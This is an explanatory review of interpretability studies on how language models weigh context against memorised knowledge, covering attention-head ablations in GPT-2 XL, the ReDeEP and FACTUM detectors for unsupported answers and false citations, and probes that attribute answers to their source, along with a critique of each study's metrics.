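Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the context and memory routes in GPT-2 XL. They chose capital-city questions that the model answered correctly from memory and put a false statement before each one, as in "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?"

They disabled parts of the model, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how the probability of its answer changed. Disabling feed-forward blocks had a large effect only in the early layers. At the last token of the prompt, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers mattered most. Jin and colleagues then blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The experiments suggest this sequence:

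1. Early feed-forward blocks add stored information to the hidden states of words in the prompt, so the state at "France" probably comes to include Paris.
2. Attention heads carry the question's relation ("capital of") to the last token, and then its subject ("France").
3. In later layers, some heads copy "Rome" from the false statement to the last token, while others extract "Paris" from the hidden state at "France".

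When GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, but blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The remembered answer therefore also depends on attention, including attention to the passage.

Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on "Rome" in a passage and raises the score of "Rome" by 2. Another head puts 60% on "France" in the same statement and raises the score of "Paris" by 3. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only candidates and start with equal scores, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 73%. The lookback ratio would treat the two heads alike because both give the passage 60% of their attention.

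A model's answer can agree with its memory but still come from the context. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one about a country's capital, and it chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention suggested that the model was now copying the capital from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name.

### Memory heads and context heads

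Jin and colleagues call the heads that promote the remembered answer memory heads and those that promote the passage's answer context heads. To find context heads, they run the model on the normal prompt but replace one head's output with its output on a prompt where an unknown-word token stands in for "Rome". All other heads keep their original outputs. With $P$ as the model's output for an answer in the normal run and $\tilde P$ as its output after the replacement, the head's score is

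$$S = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big] - \big[\tilde P(\text{Rome}) - \tilde P(\text{Paris})\big]$$

A positive score means that the head's normal output favours "Rome". A similar score is calculated for memory. Setting the outputs of heads that work against the desired source to zero raised the share of remembered answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of answers from the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on the source chosen. These figures are averages over eight models.

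They chose the heads using only the simple statements about capitals but also tested them on other material. Each cell gives the percentage of answers from memory, followed by the percentage from the passage.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed to favour memory | Heads removed to favour the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, capitals | 59.2, 40.8 | 97.9, 0.6 | 27.5, 68.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B, capitals | 46.3, 53.7 | 98.1, 1.2 | 1.6, 97.4 |
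| LLaMA2-7B, capitals in a longer text | 95.5, 4.0 | 98.0, 1.3 | 19.1, 73.4 |
| GPT-J, continents | 43.2, 56.8 | 75.1, 17.6 | 8.0, 64.9 |

These changes are good evidence that the heads affect whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. However, reducing answers from one source doesn't always increase answers from the other by the same amount. In the last row, favouring the passage cut remembered answers by 35 points but raised answers from the passage by only 8, and the remaining 27% of answers matched neither source. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not test how removing the heads affects the model's general abilities.

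### Separate scores for reading and recall

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a detector for unsupported answers from two scores. The External Context Score is meant to measure reading. For a generated token and one head, it takes the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their final-layer hidden states into a vector *e*. With *x* as the generated token's own final-layer state, the score is the cosine similarity

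$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|}$$

The Parametric Knowledge Score is meant to measure recall. It uses the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate hidden state into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. With $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ as the probabilities before and after a feed-forward block, the score is

$$K = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}}, q_{\text{after}})$$

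The detector adds up the recall scores of selected late layers and subtracts the reading scores of selected heads, with fitted weights for both.

In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average reading score in supported answers than in unsupported ones. Late feed-forward blocks had higher recall scores in unsupported answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model often attends to the right information and loses it later. This fits the earlier evidence that models can locate a fact without using it.

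Neither score identifies a source on its own. If a model recalls "Berlin" while attending to "Berlin" in the passage, the two hidden states will probably be similar and the reading score will be high. The recall score doesn't show which answer a block favors. It is 0.08 whether the block raises "Paris" from 0.3 to 0.7 at the expense of "Rome" or lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 in favor of "Rome".

Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention scores of heads that copy text and amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Each change affected the loss on supported answers more than the same change to other heads or blocks did. This shows that supported text depends on these components, but it is less direct evidence that they cause unsupported text. Jin and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks hardly mattered for capital cities, so their role may depend on the model and the task.

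### False citations

A model can state a fact correctly and still cite the wrong document for it. In an example from Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, an answer correctly gives a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that says 10 mg. To detect such citations, they calculate four scores at the digit that identifies the document:

- Contextual alignment is the cosine similarity between the digit's final hidden state and the attention-weighted average of the documents' final hidden states.
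- Sink use is the attention weight on the first token.
- Parametric force is the length of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the hidden state.
- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a layer's attention and feed-forward blocks add, $\cos(v_{\text{attn}}, v_{\text{ffn}})$.

Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. The 3-billion-parameter model produced 93 false citations out of 301, and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 107 out of 572.

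| Detector | AUROC, 3B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of token probabilities | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| ReDeEP's two scores, logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| FACTUM's four scores, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.737 |

Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5%, measured relative to 0.536. The gain over entropy for the same model is 0.066. Only a third of the citations the detector flagged in the 8B model's reports were false.

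In both models, correct citations came with greater parametric force and more attention to the first token. The first result seems to contradict ReDeEP, and Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory can confirm what the documents say. That is possible, but the length of a vector doesn't show whether the block added a remembered fact or helped format the citation. Dassen and colleagues interpret attention to the first token as a sign that the model is integrating information, but such attention often means that a head is idle.

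Correct citations had higher pathway alignment in the 3B model but lower alignment in the best detector for the 8B model. Dassen and colleagues infer that attention and feed-forward blocks reinforce each other in the smaller model and contribute different information in the larger one.

However, with two other classifiers, correct citations from the 8B model also had higher alignment. The analysis used all heads and layers for the 3B model but only the most predictive 25% for the 8B model. It also reduced each score to the summary feature that best predicted the label. The results support refitting a detector for each model, but two models and one dataset are too few to show that size caused the difference.

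### Attention and hidden states compared

Lookback Lens was more stable than its hidden-state baseline when the task changed, but in other comparisons ReDeEP had at most a small advantage over hidden-state detectors. Sun and colleagues compared ReDeEP with four such detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of human-labeled answers. The version of ReDeEP that scores individual tokens beat the best of them by 0.009 to 0.043 in AUROC on three Llama models. On a second dataset, the advantage was at most 0.01.

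Another version of ReDeEP scores larger chunks of text and did much better on the second dataset, with an AUROC of 0.735 to 0.842. It uses attention to choose pairs of chunks from the context and the answer, then measures their similarity with a separate text-embedding model. Much of its success may therefore come from comparing the texts. ReDeEP also combines attention with hidden states and feed-forward activity, so its results can't show how well attention works alone.

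*The Attribution Blind Spot* ran nine models with and without a passage and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved along one direction in each layer. A probe then used these shifts to predict whether the passage had probably been in the model's training data. The average AUROC was 0.836 for the hidden-state shifts, 0.818 for an attention-based baseline and 0.859 for the logit lens. Probes that received the full hidden states reached 0.93 to 0.99, so the compressed shifts lose much of the information.

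The known passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the unknown ones from after February 2018, so newer subjects could help distinguish the two groups, although matching passages by topic changed the AUROC by less than 0.06. On another dataset, the AUROC fell to chance. The paper attributes the drop to the known and unknown texts having different sources, but that would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart.

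Even perfectly predicting whether a model had seen a passage would not show whether the model recalled the passage or read it in its context. *The Attribution Blind Spot* acknowledges this and calls for experiments in which the source of each answer is known.

### Examples with one available source

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to create such examples from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini selected up to three named entities, such as people or places. Brink and colleagues then tested whether the model under study could recall each name without seeing it in the passage. For King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, the three tests were:

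- A dialogue in which one speaker describes the king but can't remember his name, and the model completes the other speaker's reply.
- A direct question about who was king of England during the battle.
- The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the first mention of the king.

Brink and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model produced its correct name or a close equivalent in any of the three tests, and as unknown otherwise.

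To make a memory-based example, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of a known entity from its passage and added an unfinished sentence that led up to the name, so the model being tested had to supply the name from memory. To make a context-based example, GPT-4o-mini left the name of an unknown entity in the passage and again added an unfinished sentence. It also removed a different entity, so that signs of editing would not reveal the type of example. This produced between 24,336 and 27,244 examples per model.

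The probes used the hidden states at either the first token the model generated or the last token of the entity's name. The main linear probe learned how much weight to give each layer:

$$\bar h = \sum_{l} \alpha_l h_l$$

where the layer weights $\alpha_l$ sum to one. A logistic regression then used $\bar h$ to predict whether the answer came from memory. Examples from the same Wikipedia article never appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

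| Hidden state and probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generated token, linear, final layer | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| First generated token, linear, all layers | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| First generated token, neural network, all layers | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| End of the name, linear, final layer | 0.854 | 0.904 | 0.867 |
| End of the name, linear, all layers | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
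| End of the name, neural network, all layers | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

Both kinds of probe reach the reported maximum of 0.96 after rounding. Using all layers improved the linear probe by 5.4 to 9.4 points, a little less than the 7 to 11 points stated in the paper. The learned weights were largest in the middle and upper-middle layers.

### Source, familiarity or a repeated name

For any one model, every memory-based example involves an entity the model can recall, and every context-based example involves one it failed to recall. A probe that detected only whether a name was familiar to the model could therefore score almost perfectly. The passages also differ in wording, and classifiers given only the text reached a macro-F1 of 0.648 to 0.675, partly because general words such as "countries" were more common in memory-based examples. These scores are far below the probes' scores, but a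 text classifier can't measure how familiar a name is to the model.

Brink and colleagues tested the linear probe on the first generated token in two other datasets, without retraining it. Its accuracy was 0.918 to 0.996 on SQuAD, where the model read a passage containing the answer, and 0.955 to 0.996 on WebQuestions, where it had no passage. Because each dataset represents only one source, a probe could do equally well by detecting whether the prompt contained a passage, rather than whether the model used context or memory. Additional tests on SQuAD help separate these explanations.

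| Model answers correctly without a passage | Passage in the prompt | Probe's classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | Contains the answer | Context in 91.8% to 99.6% of cases |
| Yes | Unrelated to the question | Memory in 92% of cases |
| Yes | Contains the answer | Context in 87.1% of cases |

The last two rows concern facts the model can recall, yet the probe's classification changes with the passage. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than familiarity or the presence of a passage. But a probe that detected whether the passage contained the answer would produce the same three results. In the last row, the model could have taken the answer from the passage or recalled it, as in the earlier example of Berlin. No independent label shows which it did, so the 87.1% doesn't measure the probe's accuracy.

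Brink and colleagues also tested passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The linear probe's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.724 and the neural network's to 0.541. The neural network apparently relied heavily on repeated names, and the linear probe may have done so to a lesser extent. The correct label is less certain here, because an unrelated mention might still help the model recall the name.

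In a further test, a false statement in the context contradicted a fact the model had memorized, so the model's answer indicated whether it came from context or memory. The linear probe's macro-F1 was 0.806 for Mistral, 0.771 for Llama and 0.793 for Qwen. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, trained on such conflicts, scored 0.745, 0.640 and 0.757. Results varied by subject. For Mistral, the new probe scored 0.837 on geography but 0.369 on facts about companies, which were nearly absent from the probe's training data.

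Every question in this test pairs a known fact with a passage that gives a competing answer, which rules out two of the simpler explanations. However, an answer from the passage repeats a word in the prompt, while an answer from memory usually doesn't. A probe could succeed by detecting this repetition, and so could a person comparing the answer with the passage. Repetition doesn't distinguish the two sources when they give the same answer.

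A better test would use pairs of questions about equally familiar names, with the same answer in the passage, and would include independent evidence of whether the model used the passage or its memory.

### Errors when the source is mismatched

Brink and colleagues then examined whether a mismatched source goes with wrong answers. They used questions that required memory because the passage was unrelated, and questions that required the passage because the model had failed to answer without it. A mismatch meant that the probe assigned the answer to the other source. They compared error rates using the relative risk,

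$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{error rate with a mismatched source}}{\text{error rate with a matched source}}$$

Errors were up to about 70% more frequent when the model needed memory but the probe indicated context, and about 30% more frequent when it needed the passage but the probe indicated memory. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers were wrong when the probe indicated the source the model needed, up to about 34% would be wrong in the first case and about 26% in the second.

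The association was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the mismatch caused the errors. A confusing question could make both a wrong answer and an unusual hidden state more likely.

The 30% figure also raises doubts about the probe. The model had failed these questions without the passage, so answers from memory should nearly always be wrong. If the error rate with a matched source was 30%, the rate with a mismatch would be only 39%, so 61% of the answers the probe attributed to memory would be right. Unless the model also did very badly when the source matched, many of those answers probably came from the passage and the probe misclassified them.

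A correct classification doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. If a model misreads a sentence in the passage, even a perfect source probe would label the resulting answer as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues found that many errors remained even when the source matched. Their probe also gives one label per answer, and they note that it works poorly on text with no clear entity to classify. A sentence that takes a name from the passage and a date from memory would need a separate label for each.
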